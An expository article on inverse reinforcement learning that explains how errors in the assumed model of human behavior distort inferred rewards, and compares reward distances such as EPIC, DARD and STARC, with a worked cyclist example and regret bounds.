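# Error bounds on inferred rewards when the model of human behavior is wrong

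## Inferring what someone wants from what they do

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is an area of machine learning that infers what people want from their behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning searches for behavior that earns a high total on a given numerical score for each step, while IRL takes observed behavior, usually a person's, and looks for a score that would explain it. Economists work on nearly the same problem under the name dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both fields in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the largest published application they know of, developers fitted a score with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips from Google Maps data, to capture how travelers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

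People use IRL for two purposes. An engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill needs a reward function that produces good copies, and it matters little whether the demonstrator had that reward function in mind. Someone who wants to know what people prefer, perhaps so that a machine can act on their behalf, needs a reward function that describes those preferences accurately. The error bounds discussed here matter mainly for the second purpose, which is also the focus of *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

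### States, actions and rewards

A cyclist riding to work will serve as an example. The example, its numbers and its calculations are invented and don't come from the works cited. The cyclist's *states* are the situations she can be in: at home, at the park gate, at the bridge, or at the office. Her *actions* are what she can do in each state. From home she can ride to the park gate or to the bridge. At the park gate she chooses between a lake path and a woodland path, and at the bridge between a cycle lane and a car lane. All four routes lead to the office, where the trip ends. In general, an action can have several possible results, and a *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. In this example, each action leads to one state with certainty.

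A *policy* is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. A *reward function* R represents what she wants by assigning a number to each step. Suppose R assigns 0 to the first leg whichever way she goes, 2 to either path through the park, 2.5 to the cycle lane on the bridge, and −5 to the car lane.

Later rewards usually count for less. A *discount factor* γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, so the *return* of a trip is

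R(first step) + γ R(second step) + γ² R(third step) + …

With γ = 0.9, the bridge and its cycle lane give her 0 + 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25. Either route through the park gives 1.8, and the car lane gives −4.5. The *expected return* of a policy is its average return over the randomness in the policy and in the world. The *policy ordering* ranks all policies by expected return. The optimal action value Q⋆(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At home, Q⋆ is 2.25 for the bridge and 1.8 for the park.

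To get from behavior back to reward, a learning algorithm needs a *behavioral model*, a function that takes a reward function and returns the policy a person with that reward would follow. Write f for the model that the learner assumes and g for the true one. The person has a true reward R⋆ and behaves according to g(R⋆). The learner sees this policy and settles on some reward R̂ that would have produced it under f:

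f(R̂) = g(R⋆)

In the equation, the policy is fully known, as it would be after unlimited observation, so any error in R̂ does not come from too little data.

### Three standard behavioral models

Most IRL algorithms assume one of three models of human behavior. The simplest is *optimality*, in which the person always takes an action with the highest Q⋆. An optimal cyclist takes the bridge every morning and never rides in the car lane.

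*Boltzmann rationality* allows for mistakes, and makes costly ones rarer than cheap ones. The probability of action a in state s is

exp(β Q⋆(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q⋆(s, b)), with the sum running over all available actions b.

The inverse temperature β (beta) sets how consistently the person picks the better action. The cyclist takes the bridge on 61% of mornings at β = 1 and on 99% at β = 10.

In the third model, *maximal causal entropy*, randomness is part of the goal. The person maximizes expected return plus a bonus at each step of α times the entropy of her choice, which measures how evenly she spreads her probability over the actions. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann one, with 1/α in place of β, but the action values differ because the value of reaching a state now depends on all the options there, not only the best. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification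 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) motivates this with a traveler who prefers a direct train to a slightly faster route with connections she might miss. The cyclist's park has a similar advantage, since both paths out of it are good. With α = 1, being at the park gate is worth log(e² + e²) = 2.69 to her and being at the bridge is worth log(e^2.5 + e^−5) = 2.50, so she now takes the bridge on only 46% of mornings.

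Economists derive this last formula differently. In their version, the person always chooses the best action, but her choices look random to the observer because part of her reward is a random shock that the observer cannot see. Rawat and Rust show that when the shocks follow a particular bell-like distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the choice probabilities match the formula.

All three models also assume that the person's policy stays the same throughout. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), earlier work made this assumption even when it tried to model human error more realistically.

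### Ambiguity and misspecification

R̂ can differ from R⋆ for two reasons. The first, *ambiguity*, is present even when f is exactly right, because several rewards can lead to the same behavior. For example, adding 0.9 to the cyclist's reward for riding to the park and subtracting 1 from the reward for each of the two paths out of it doesn't change her behavior. The loss comes one step later, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the gain. This is an instance of *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(state) to the reward of every step, where Φ(s) can be any number for each state. Here Φ is 1 at the park gate and 0 everywhere else. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem for the entropy model, that behavior determines the reward only up to such a shift, however rich the data.

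Counting helps explain this. A reward that depends on the state and the action has one entry for each pair. A policy has one fewer free number in every state, because its probabilities there must add up to 1. The policy therefore leaves one number per state undetermined, and Φ supplies exactly one number per state. Rawat and Rust also give an extreme case, in which the reward is the logarithm of each action's observed probability. Under the entropy model with α = 1, this reward fits any policy that gives every action some chance. The probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the value of every state is log 1 = 0, and the future has no effect on the calculation. A cyclist who plans ahead would then look like someone who simply enjoys each turn as she makes it.

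How much harm ambiguity does depends on the model of behavior. Skalse and Abate proved that under Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, behavior determines the reward up to potential shaping and *next-state redistribution*, which changes how reward depends on the next state while keeping its expected value for each state and action. Neither affects the policy ordering. A learner with the right model therefore infers a reward that ranks every policy correctly, provided that the reward is used in the same environment and with the same discount factor. If the model assumes optimal behavior instead, far more rewards fit what the person does. A cyclist who always takes the bridge would behave the same whether she rated the park just below it or loathed the park.

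Rawat and Rust point out that two rewards that predict the same behavior in one environment can predict different behavior when actions have different outcomes. An experimenter can remove much of this ambiguity by observing a person in two sufficiently different environments.

The other source of error is *misspecification*, where f differs from g. Suppose the cyclist follows the entropy model with α = 1 and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 1. The learner sees her choose the park on 54% of mornings. Under its model a person picks the better option more often, so it infers that the park is better. One reward that fits her behavior perfectly is the same as her true reward except that it gives the ride to the park 0.62 instead of 0. The park then comes to 0.62 + 1.8 = 2.42, against 2.25 for the bridge. Every other reward that fits ranks the policies in the same way, so choosing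 a different one would not correct the error. More mornings of data would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong ranking. A navigation app that optimized R̂ would send her through the park every day, for a true return of 1.8 when she could have had 2.25. The difference of 0.45 is the *regret*, which is the true reward lost by optimizing the inferred reward instead of the true one.

No one expects the standard models of human behavior to be exactly right. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, a plain-language account of their work, Skalse and Abate (2023) cite observable differences between human data and data generated from these models. They add that a better model reduces misspecification but will never remove it outside very narrow domains.

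### When a wrong model is good enough

A wrong model might still give a nearly right reward. To make "nearly" precise, Skalse and Abate fix a set of candidate rewards and a distance d between them. Their usual choice for d is the STARC distance, which is 0 when two rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite ways. Given a tolerance ε (epsilon), the assumed model f is *ε-robust to misspecification with g* when four conditions hold:

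1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, for all candidate rewards R₁ and R₂.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε, for all candidate rewards R₁ and R₂.
3. Every policy that g can produce is one that f can produce.
4. f and g differ on at least one candidate reward.

Condition 1 is the central requirement. If R₁ is the inferred reward and R₂ is the true one, it guarantees that the inferred reward is within ε of the true reward, whatever the true reward is. The cyclist's case violates this condition for any small ε.

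Condition 2 limits ambiguity by requiring f to be accurate on data from f itself, even when the actual data come from g. It is needed because condition 1 can hold by luck. Skalse and Abate give an example with four rewards, where R₁ and R₂ are close together, R₃ and R₄ are close together, and the two pairs are far apart. The model f assigns the same policy to R₂ and R₃, so a learner using f can't distinguish them from that policy. The learner would still do well on data from g, but only because g never produces that policy. Condition 2 excludes such cases. It also excludes the optimality model for every sufficiently small ε, whatever g is, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions.

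The third condition ensures that the learner never observes behavior that is impossible under its model. If f yields only deterministic policies and the cyclist splits her mornings between two routes, no reward fits her behavior. The result then depends on the details of the algorithm, so a general theorem cannot cover this case. An algorithm that handles impossible data sensibly might not need this condition. The fourth condition is a matter of terminology, since it would be odd to call a model misspecified with respect to itself.

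This definition is worst-case, so a single pair of rewards that breaks condition 1 makes f fail, even if f would do well for nearly every reward a real person might have. A proof that a model is not ε-robust therefore shows that no guarantee exists, but not that inference usually goes wrong. Choosing the candidate set carefully brings the worst case closer to what usually happens. If the true reward is in the set with probability at least 1 − δ, and the learner picks from the set whenever something there fits, then ε-robustness on that set gives an error of at most ε with at least that probability.

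### Why the same data cannot supply the model

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behavior alone cannot separate the behavioral model from the reward, so learning both together from behavior alone does not avoid the problem. The paper describes a person as a pair (p, R), where the planner p is a behavioral model in the sense used above and R is the reward, and it assumes the learner knows the person's policy completely. Even then, any reward is compatible with any policy, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and outputs that policy.

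That planner is absurd, but a second construction is harder to dismiss. For any planner p, define its opposite, −p, as the planner that does with a reward R whatever p would do with −R. Then −p with reward −R behaves exactly as p does with R, because the two minus signs cancel. A perfectly rational person with reward R and a perfectly anti-rational person with reward −R therefore behave identically. The optimal cyclist takes the bridge and the cycle lane because that is the best trip available. A cyclist with all her rewards reversed who always chose the worst trip would take the same route. Watching them in other cities would not help tell them apart, because the signs cancel in every environment. If a machine inferred −R for a person whose reward was R, and maximized it, it would bring about the outcomes she least wants.

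Armstrong and Mindermann found that preferring the simplest explanation does not help, where simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) takes only a few extra symbols, so the two are about equally simple. Some useless pairs are also close to the simplest possible, such as a person who wants nothing and follows the policy anyway, or one who wants only to perform each action that she performs. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the explanation people would consider sensible is more complex than these, because an accurate account of human bias would need so much detail. Their proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair short.

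The same obstacle appears in newer work with more realistic biases. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) modeled a user who repeatedly picks among options that either succeed or fail, and who sometimes misperceives the result. If the chance of misperception is fixed, the user's choices have exactly the same distribution as those of an unbiased user whose options have different success rates. Suppose she recognizes 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes. She then treats an option that succeeds half the time as if it succeeded 55% of the time. No method that observes only her actions can do better than guessing whether she is biased. An observer who intervenes by forcing a run of failures on one option can detect confirmation bias, in which a user discounts bad news about an option she already believes in. An unbiased user gives the option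 up, while a biased one stays with it. This test can fail to detect a fixed chance of misperception.

Reward inference is still not hopeless. People routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share what the paper calls *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from any amount of observation. A learner needs such assumptions too, and a behavioral model is one way to specify them. Even a careful modeler will get some of them slightly wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to only a small error in the inferred reward.

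## Measuring how far apart two rewards are

Euclidean distance is a poor guide to whether two reward functions lead to the same choices. In a small environment, a reward function is a list of numbers, and the Euclidean distance between two of them is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their entries. The cyclist's reward R has six entries, one for each step she can take, and its distance from zero is 6.26. Multiplying every entry by 100 gives a reward that ranks all policies exactly as R does but lies 620 away from it. Dividing every entry of R by 100 instead gives a reward that lies only 0.13 from its own negative, although those two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues reject Euclidean distance for these two reasons in *STARC* (2023). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan apply it to reward parameters in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference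 to Misspecified Human Models* (2022).

Another common approach is to train a policy on the inferred reward and measure how much true reward it earns. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, point out that this is slow and can be misleading. A good reward looks bad if the training algorithm fails to optimize it. The test can also miss errors in the reward. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, while the learned reward ranks A first but puts C above B. The trained policy correctly goes to A, so the test misses the error. If A later becomes unreachable, the policy goes to C, the user's least favorite. Checking the reward against held-out data can miss errors too, because optimizing a reward leads to situations that the data may not include.

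### Rewards that rank every policy the same way

A better distance would be 0 whenever two rewards rank all policies identically. In 2023 Skalse and Abate showed that, for a given environment and discount factor, this happens exactly when the rewards differ only by some combination of potential shaping, next-state redistribution, and multiplication by a positive number.

The middle column of the table applies two of them to the cyclist's reward R, doubling it and then shaping it with Φ = 10 at the bridge and 0 everywhere else. The right-hand column is R̂, the reward the learner wrongly inferred in the earlier example.

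| | True reward R | Doubled and shaped | Inferred reward R̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home to park gate | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |
| Home to bridge | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Either park path | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Cycle lane | 2.5 | −5 | 2.5 |
| Car lane | −5 | −20 | −5 |
| Return through the park | 1.8 | 3.6 | 2.42 |
| Return by the cycle lane | 2.25 | 4.5 | 2.25 |
| Return by the car lane | −4.5 | −9 | −4.5 |
| Euclidean distance from R | 0 | 19.2 | 0.62 |

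The middle column ranks the routes the same way as R, although it looks very different from R and even makes the cycle lane unpleasant. The 9 gained on the way to the bridge offsets the 10 lost in each lane, so every return is twice what it is under R. The right-hand column differs from R in only one entry, but it ranks the wrong route first. The Euclidean distance from R is about 30 times larger for the harmless change in the middle column than for the harmful one in the right-hand column.

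Shaping never changes how policies rank, because its terms cancel along any path. The first step adds γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the next adds γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) after discounting, and so on. This leaves only −Φ(s₀) and a last term that discounting shrinks to zero. The starting state does not depend on the policy, so every policy's expected return shifts by the same amount. Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping. For example, with γ = 0.9, setting Φ = −10 in every state adds exactly 1 to each step.

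As an example of next-state redistribution, suppose the cycle lane gets the cyclist to the office early on half of her mornings and late on the other half. A reward of 3.5 for arriving early and 1.5 for arriving late averages the same as a reward of 2.5 for both. Redistribution also allows any reward for a transition that never happens, such as a jump from home straight to the office.

Skalse and Abate also describe a looser equivalence, which requires only that two rewards have the same optimal policies. But a learner that cannot reach the optimum, or must choose between two imperfect policies, also needs the rest of the ranking. The distances below are therefore meant to compare how two rewards rank all policies, though some capture this more fully than others.

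### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these distances, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). It has two stages. The first removes potential shaping by replacing each reward with a standard version:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here S and S′ are states drawn independently from some fixed distribution, A is an action drawn from another, and E is the average over these draws. Shaping R with a potential Φ adds γΦ(s′) to the reward for the step. It also lowers the average reward for leaving s′ by Φ(s′), so the term γR(s′, A, S′) contributes −γΦ(s′), which cancels the addition. The term −R(s, A, S′) cancels the shaping's −Φ(s) in the same way, and the last term removes the remaining constants. All shaped versions of a reward therefore become the same function.

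The second stage measures how strongly the two standard versions are correlated over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions. If ρ is their Pearson correlation, then

EPIC distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

Positive scaling doesn't change correlation, so rewards that differ only by shaping and positive scaling are at distance 0. Perfectly anti-correlated rewards are at distance 1. The distance also satisfies the triangle inequality, which saves work when the true reward is hard to query. If a stand-in that is easier to query is within 0.05 of the true reward, and a learned reward is within 0.10 of the stand-in, then the learned reward is within 0.15 of the true reward.

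Neither formula uses the transition function, by design, because a reward learned in one environment may later guide behavior in another, where actions have different effects. Gleave and colleagues illustrate the benefit with two rewards on a three-by-three grid. Path marks out a route, and Cliff gives a penalty of 4 for falling off an edge. If every move succeeds, both rewards have the same optimal policy, so training a policy on each would show no difference. If the ground is slippery, the best policy under Cliff takes a detour, with a penalty of 1, to stay away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27 whether or not the ground is slippery.

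Gleave and colleagues also tested EPIC on learned rewards, using a maze where a point has to move around a wall to reach a goal. They trained policies on each reward in the original maze and in a second maze with the wall moved. The distances below use a coverage distribution that mixes random and expert behavior, and the returns are the true reward the trained policies earned.

| Source of the reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
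|---|---|---|---|
| The true reward itself | 0.00004 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons between trajectories | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Adversarial IRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage", built to fool the distance | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

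Small distances were associated with good returns in both mazes, including the one not used to train the rewards. The two adversarial IRL methods, which train a reward and a policy together, show why it helps to examine the reward itself. Their jointly trained policies did well in the original maze, with returns of −5.43 and −5.05, but policies trained from scratch on the same rewards did badly.

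The last row shows that the distance can depend heavily on the coverage distribution. Mirage is identical to the true reward except near one spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random exploration rarely reaches that spot and an expert never goes there, so the distance was only 0.017 with random coverage and 0.00005 with expert coverage. A policy trained on Mirage still does not pursue the real goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering all plausible transitions and leaving out impossible ones, such as teleporting.

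### DARD and STARC

A distance that works for every environment has to treat all transitions as possible. Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) in 2022 for environments whose transition function is known. It keeps EPIC's two stages, but computes the averages in the first stage using next states that the environment would produce. Skalse and colleagues point out that the corrected reward is not always a shaped version of the original, so it may not rank policies in the same way. They add that rewards for impossible transitions can still affect the distance, and that Wulfe and colleagues did not prove any bound on regret.

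STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison, takes the environment into account from the start. It is a family of distances, all built in the same way, and Skalse and Abate use the following member of it to study misspecification:

1. Among all the rewards that differ from R by potential shaping and next-state redistribution, take the one with the smallest Euclidean length.
2. Divide it by its length, so that the result has length 1. If the length is 0, leave it as it is.
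3. Do the same for the other reward, and take half the Euclidean distance between the two results.

Step 1 removes shaping and redistribution, and step 2 removes scaling. By the theorem above, these are exactly the differences that leave the ranking of policies unchanged, so the distance is 0 only for rewards that rank all policies the same way.

The cyclist's example is small enough to calculate. Her environment is deterministic, so redistribution affects only impossible transitions, and step 1 sets their rewards to 0. Her trip ends at the office, so Φ stays at 0 there, which leaves a value of Φ to choose for home, the park gate and the bridge. The choice that makes the reward smallest is 0.34, 1.53 and −0.78. It turns R into

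(1.04, −1.04, 0.47, 0.47, 3.28, −4.22),

with the two first legs first, then the two park paths, the cycle lane and the car lane. Its length is 5.58. The same procedure turns the inferred reward R̂ into

(1.26, −1.26, 0.57, 0.57, 3.18, −4.32),

with length 5.71. After division by their lengths, the two lie 0.062 apart, so the STARC distance is 0.031.

The distance is small, even though the mistake changes her best route, because R̂ matches R on her strongest preference, which is to avoid the car lane. The park and the cycle lane are nearly as good as each other, so ranking them in the wrong order loses little reward compared with a really bad policy. A small STARC distance therefore does not guarantee that the best policy under R̂ is also the best under R.

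Finding the smallest equivalent reward is computationally impractical in large environments. Value-Adjusted Levelling (VAL), another member of the family, needs less computation. It starts with a fixed policy, such as one that acts at random, and computes the value V(s) of each state, which is the expected return from following that policy from s. It then replaces each reward with the average of R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the possible next states S′. This is shaping with V as the potential, followed by redistribution. It needs only samples from the environment and an estimate of V. For the cyclist, VAL with a random policy gives a distance of 0.035 instead of 0.031.

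### Distance as an angle

STARC has a simple geometric meaning, which is easiest to see in an environment with one state. The derivation and example here do not come from the works cited. Suppose the cyclist buys a drink every morning and each choice brings her back to the same situation the next day. Her reward is then a list with one number per drink. There is only one next state, so redistribution changes nothing, and shaping can only add the same constant to every entry. Viewed as a vector, the list is shortest when that constant is minus the average of the entries, so step 1 subtracts the mean.

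Call the two mean-centered lists, scaled to length 1, u and v, and let θ be the angle between them. By the law of cosines, the squared distance between u and v is 1 + 1 − 2 cos θ, so

STARC distance = ½ √(2 − 2 cos θ) = √((1 − cos θ)/2) = sin(θ/2).

For mean-centered lists, cos θ equals the Pearson correlation. In a one-state problem, STARC therefore agrees with EPIC if EPIC gives every action equal weight. With more states, the formula sin(θ/2) still holds for STARC, but θ is then the angle between the smallest rewards equivalent to each of the two being compared.

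Suppose her true reward is 3 for tea, 2 for coffee and 1 for juice. The table shows what happens when a machine infers a different reward and orders the drink that scores highest under it.

| Inferred reward (tea, coffee, juice) | Angle | STARC distance | Drink ordered | True reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 60° | 0.50 | Tea | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 60° | 0.50 | Coffee | 1 |
| 2, 0, 2 | 90° | 0.71 | Tea or juice | 0 or 2 |
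| 2, 1, 3 | 120° | 0.87 | Juice | 2 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 180° | 1.00 | Juice | 2 |

A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, and perpendicular rewards are 0.71 apart. Two rewards picked at random in a large environment are almost perpendicular, so their distance is near 0.71. Skalse and Abate instead write that almost all pairs of rewards lie close to 0.5, and they describe rewards at that distance as nearly orthogonal. The figure of 0.5 is correct when one of the rewards is *trivial*, meaning that it gives every policy the same return. Step 1 shrinks a trivial reward to zero, which lies at distance 1 from any list of length 1, and half of that is 0.5. When a theorem rules out any guarantee better than 0.5, the error in question is about 60 degrees. An error of that size is still serious, because among three drinks it is enough to swap the best and the second best.

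The first two rows have the same distance but different losses, because the last column counts only the loss from the drink the machine orders when all three are available. On a day without tea, the machine would order juice instead of coffee under the inferred reward in the first row, and she would lose 1 then as well.

### Bounds on regret

A distance is most useful if it limits how much true reward someone can lose. For EPIC, Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from following the best policy for an inferred reward R̂, when the true reward is R, is at most

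16 K ‖R‖₂ × (EPIC distance between R and R̂) / (1 − γ),

where ‖R‖₂ measures the size of R. The number K describes how well the coverage distribution matches the behavior in question. It has to be large enough that K times the coverage of any transition is at least the probability that either optimal policy makes that transition at any given time. If coverage is uniform, K need never exceed the number of states squared times the number of actions. For an invented environment with 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, that gives K = 400, and the factor in front of ‖R‖₂ times the distance comes to 16 × 400 × 10 = 64,000. So the bound is often far too loose to use as a number. It does establish that regret goes to zero as the distance does, and it holds whatever the environment's dynamics, provided that coverage is adequate.

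Skalse and colleagues ask for a different kind of bound. They consider any two policies π₁ and π₂ for which the inferred reward rates π₂ at least as high as π₁, and look at how much true reward is lost by moving from π₁ to π₂. This covers the move from the truly best policy to the one that the inferred reward puts first, but also every partial or clumsy optimization. They then compare the loss with the range of the true reward, which is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the worst. A distance d is *sound* if there is a constant U such that

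loss ≤ U × range × d

for all pairs of rewards and all such pairs of policies. It is *complete* if there is also a positive constant L such that, for every pair of rewards, some such pair of policies loses at least L × range × d. Soundness means that a small distance is enough for low worst-case regret, and completeness means that low worst-case regret requires a small distance. All STARC distances have both properties.

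The cyclist's range is 2.25 − (−4.5) = 6.75. Switching from the bridge to the park, which has a higher return under R̂, loses 0.45, or 6.7% of the range. The largest loss comes from replacing a policy of always taking the cycle lane with one that goes through the park on 97.5% of mornings and rides in the car lane on the rest. Both policies have an expected return of 2.25 under R̂, but the mixed policy is worth only 1.65 under her true reward, so the loss is 0.60, or 9.0% of the range. With a STARC distance of 0.031, U has to be at least 2.9 in this environment.

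The proof of soundness uses the fact that if two rewards never differ by more than δ on a single step, then no policy's return differs by more than δ + γδ + γ²δ + …, which equals δ/(1 − γ). Switching to a policy that the wrong reward ranks at least as high as the old one can therefore lose at most twice that amount, because the error applies to the returns of both policies. Applying this to the standardized rewards and then undoing the scaling gives the bound.

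The proof of completeness is geometric. A policy's expected return is the sum, over all transitions, of the transition's reward times the discounted number of times the policy makes that transition. Returns are therefore linear in these visit counts. If two standardized rewards point in different directions, there are two policies that have equal returns under one reward and different returns under the other, and the difference grows with the angle between the rewards. Such policies exist whatever the two rewards are, because the possible visit counts always fill some small ball within the space they can occupy.

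Any two distances that are both sound and complete agree up to constant factors. Skalse and colleagues conclude that no other distance should improve substantially on STARC. But the theorem does not limit how large these factors are, so there may be more room for improvement than this conclusion suggests. The factors depend on the environment, and the proof's bound on U grows as γ approaches 1.

### Why EPIC fails this test

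EPIC is neither sound nor complete in this sense, because it does not remove next-state redistribution. Soundness fails, for example, if the cyclist's R and its negative are both changed to give a reward of a million for getting from home to the office in one step. No action can do this, so the two rewards still rank all policies in opposite orders. But if the coverage distribution includes that impossible step, the million dominates both rewards and they become almost perfectly correlated. Their EPIC distance is then close to 0, while the regret is as large as it can be. Skalse and colleagues use the same idea to prove that EPIC is unsound in every environment.

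This is consistent with the earlier bound, which compares regret with the size of R. In the example, that size is about a million, so even a tiny distance allows a regret of 6.75. Skalse and colleagues argue that the loss should be measured as a share of what the person could have had, rather than against the size of R.

Skalse and Abate show that EPIC is incomplete using two rewards that are nonzero for only one action in one state. The first reward is 1 if the action leads back to the same state and a small positive number if it leads to another, and the second swaps these values. In any environment, both favor taking that action more often, so they rank policies identically, but their EPIC distance is above 0. Skalse and Abate add that redistribution alone can produce two versions of the same reward with an EPIC distance arbitrarily close to 1. The standard behavioral models predict the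 same behavior for both versions, so they would all fail the definition of ε-robustness for every ε below 1, even with no misspecification. That makes EPIC unusable for the theorems on misspecification.

How much these failures matter depends on what the reward is for. If the environment is fixed, rewards for impossible transitions are irrelevant, and a distance should ignore them. If the reward may later guide behavior in a new environment, some of those transitions may be possible there, and EPIC takes them into account. A distance that ignores the dynamics can't be complete in that setting anyway. Gleave and colleagues give the example of an environment that moves to a random state regardless of the action. All policies have the same return there, so the regret is 0 for every pair of rewards, and no such distance can guarantee a positive lower bound on it. Skalse and colleagues, who include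 Gleave, reply that one can compute STARC with the new environment's transition function. This requires knowing that environment or being able to sample from it.

### How well the distances track regret

Skalse and colleagues also compared the distances experimentally. They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured the distance and the regret for 49,152 pairs of rewards. Two random rewards are nearly always close to perpendicular, so they also included rewards at intermediate steps between one random reward and another. They counted only the loss between optimal policies as regret, averaged over the two directions and divided by the range. They tried 223 measures, which combined different ways of standardizing, scaling and comparing rewards.

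| Measure | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|
| Plain Euclidean distance | 0.304 |
| EPIC, original form | 0.778 |
| DARD, original form | 0.782 |
| STARC with VAL, same norms as EPIC and DARD | 0.856 |
| Best variant based on EPIC | 0.830 |
| Best variant based on DARD | 0.861 |
| Best variant of STARC with VAL | 0.873 |

Plain Euclidean distance did badly, as expected from the argument against it. VAL did better than EPIC's standardization in 40 of the 42 combinations in which Skalse and colleagues tried both. But some of VAL's lead over the original EPIC and DARD comes from the measure of length. Adding up absolute values instead of squares helped all three methods, and the best variant of DARD slightly outperformed VAL with squares. The highest correlation, 0.876, came from a version of VAL that removes shaping but not redistribution, combined with a measure of length that gives unlikely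 transitions little weight. They did not test the version with the smallest equivalent reward, which the misspecification theorems use, because it takes too long to compute.

They also estimated a STARC distance for a simulated robot arm. Its states and actions are continuous, so the distance has to be estimated from samples. Without the final halving, the scale runs from 0 to 2. A shaped copy of the true reward should have been at 0 but came out at 0.90. A random reward came out at 1.38, close to the 1.41 of a perpendicular pair, and the negative of the true reward came out at 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates were in the right order but were the wrong size, probably because the calculation adds up absolute differences and noise can only increase them. Sampled distances like these can be used to rank several candidate rewards, but not to show that one of them is within a given ε of the truth.

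### Comparing rewards from limited data

In *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025) study what happens when only a few transitions are available. A ten-by-ten grid would have at least 10,000 transitions if a move could lead from any cell to any other, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400. EPIC's averages include rewards for many of the transitions the agent cannot make. A dataset of real behavior does not contain these rewards, and the missing values distort the distance. DARD is also sensitive to missing transitions. Nyanhongo and colleagues object to VAL because estimating state values can take nearly as much computation as training policies, which comparing rewards directly is meant to avoid.

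An alternative, the Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD), adds further averages to EPIC's correction so that it depends less on full coverage. It was tested in seven domains, ranging from grids to the strategy game StarCraft II and the hospital records in MIMIC-IV. One experiment used the distances to compare rewards inferred by IRL and identify which agent had produced a given behavior. SRRD gave smaller distances between rewards from the same agent, and larger distances between rewards from different agents, than the earlier measures did. This is evidence that SRRD can tell agents apart, but not that it bounds the regret of optimizing the wrong reward.

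*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) uses a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare how a person and a reward function rank distributions of trajectories (possible courses of events). Shaping could affect this comparison because it changes each trajectory's return by an amount that depends on where the trajectory starts. The paper proves that shaping doesn't change the ranking if trajectories go on forever and the distributions share the same starting conditions. Gleave and colleagues found the same problem in 2020 with a simpler measure, the correlation between the total returns of two rewards. In a task with random starting positions, that measure put two equivalent rewards 0.56 apart, while their EPIC distance was below 0.001.

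## A person who acts as if they had a slightly different reward

Suppose a learner has the right model of how the cyclist makes choices, but she plans her rides as if the cycle lane were worth 2.4 to her when it is really worth 2.5. The learner will infer a reward that is only slightly wrong, with 2.4 in place of 2.5. In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that, for Boltzmann rationality, maximal causal entropy and many other models, a learner can tolerate misspecification only if the person behaves exactly as the model predicts for someone with a slightly different reward.

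### The exact condition

The theorem applies to any model f that *separates rewards up to policy ordering*, meaning that two rewards are at distance 0 whenever f gives them the same policy. Let t be a function that turns each candidate reward into a candidate reward. Then f is ε-robust to a different model g exactly when some t satisfies

g(R) = f(t(R)) and d(R, t(R)) ≤ ε, for every candidate reward R.

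Such a t is enough for robustness. If the true reward is R⋆, the learner observes the policy f(t(R⋆)) and infers a reward R̂ with f(R̂) = f(t(R⋆)). Since f gives two rewards the same policy only if they are at distance 0, R̂ is at distance 0 from t(R⋆), which is within ε of R⋆. By the triangle inequality, R̂ is within ε of R⋆. The other conditions for robustness follow directly. If f could give the same policy for rewards up to ε apart, the same argument would only bound the error by 2ε.

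For the converse, suppose that f is ε-robust to g. Then for every reward R, there is a reward t(R) from which f produces the policy g(R). By the definition of robustness, t(R) is within ε of R.

The converse shows that t(R) is the reward that the learner would infer from a person whose true reward is R. Even with the theorem, then, checking whether a particular human bias is harmless requires working out, for every candidate reward, which reward the biased person would appear to have. Skalse and Abate call their conditions opaque, and then study particular kinds of misspecification separately.

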